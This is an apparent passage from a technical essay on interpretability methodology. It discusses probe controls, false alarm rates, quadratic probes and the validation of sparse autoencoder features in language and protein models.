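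Positive controls in studies of language models usually test for a representation with a different shape from the one in question. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) asked whether models that combine several sources register that a source contains impossible numbers, such as an invalid confidence interval. The researchers trained probes on one subject area and tested them on another. Linear probes scored 0.52 to 0.56 and MLP probes 0.53 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. As a positive control, the researchers used the same kinds of probe to look for flaws in a source's methodology.

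| Model | Linear probe on methodology | MLP probe on methodology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

This null result is much stronger evidence than a single failed probe, because the control shows that the probes can find a signal that carries over between subjects. Within one subject, a probe for impossible numbers scored 0.995 in OLMo, so the null result applies only to a general representation of numerical validity. *Trust, but Don't Verify* concludes that the limits of the probe don't explain the result. That goes a little too far, because linear probes read the control better than the MLP did, so the control doesn't show that the MLP would have found a code that linear probes miss.

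*The Geometric Alignment Tax* (2026) found that linear and MLP probes recovered species-level information from ProtMamba, a protein model, no better than chance, although both did well above chance on short sequences in another model, OpenFold. The paper concludes that ProtMamba doesn't encode the information in any geometric format, but the failure of two kinds of probe can't establish that, since both kinds also failed almost completely on the onion codes in small GRUs.

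### Labels, groups of atoms and false alarms

A search can also cover more kinds of representation without using a probe that can learn almost anything. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes that a family of probes should be able to give the same answers after any reversible stretch, rotation or shift of the activation space. Quadratic probes meet this condition, and they can separate the weekday circle from its centre and read the colour of a disc in Othello-GPT. If a linear probe fails and a quadratic one succeeds, the next step is to check whether different labels would make the property linear, as they did in Othello-GPT.

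Reporting results for several sets of labels would help even when every probe is linear. For emotion, researchers could use separate labels for the speaker and the listener, for valence and arousal, and for mild and extreme cases. Each added set makes it more likely that one will give a positive result by chance, so researchers also have to report the sets that found nothing.

Atoms need a similar check because an atom's label describes what activates it but not how often it fails to activate when it should. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests this by generating new texts that fit an atom's description and counting how many activate the atom. In one comparison, eight atoms whose descriptions scored over 0.9 for accuracy were active on none of the new texts, although flaws in those texts may explain three of the eight cases. Searching for those concepts by looking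 up the right label would probably give a null result. Examining groups of related atoms, as with the weekday clusters, should raise the detection rate, especially when an autoencoder has spread a curve over many atoms.

All these additions can also raise the false alarm rate. Suppose a broader search detects 80% of nonlinear codes, which brings the average detection rate in our example to 87%. With a false alarm rate of 5%, a positive result makes the representation 95% likely. If the extra flexibility raises the false alarm rate to 50%, a positive result makes it only 64% likely, and a null result also becomes less informative. Unrestricted maps are the extreme case, since they can match an algorithm to almost any network.

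Whether a probe's result is misleading depends on the claim it is used to support. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) took activations from several models and removed everything linearly predictable from a material's chemical composition. It then tried to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, from what remained. A linear probe had an R² of about −0.003, but a method based on decision trees reached 0.68 to 0.95. The paper treats the second result as inflated and recommends linear probes, which is right if the question is what remains linearly accessible. But the activations still contain information about composition, so the linear probe's null result is a false negative if the question is whether any such information remains.

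Running the same search on an untrained network gives a baseline for the false alarm rate. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that, in several tests, common measures of atom interpretability gave similar scores for trained networks and networks with random weights. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) limits false discoveries with a statistical method. It adds artificial copies of the atoms' scores that have no link to the labels and accepts only atoms that clearly outperform their copies. In one analysis, it accepted 129 atoms, with at most 10% expected to be false discoveries. Neither check measures how many real features the search missed.

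*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) comes closest to measuring both kinds of error on real language models. For autoencoders trained on two Pythia models, it labelled each atom with the next token that was most overrepresented when the atom was active. This test correctly rejected all 16 fake atoms, including random directions and scrambled copies. The experimenters then removed strongly labelled atoms one at a time and checked whether the model became worse specifically at predicting the labelled token. Removal had this effect for 45% of these atoms, compared with 0.5% of control atoms with similar activity. The other 55% could include atoms whose labels are right, so the experimenters also ran the removal test on positive controls to see how often it misses a real effect.
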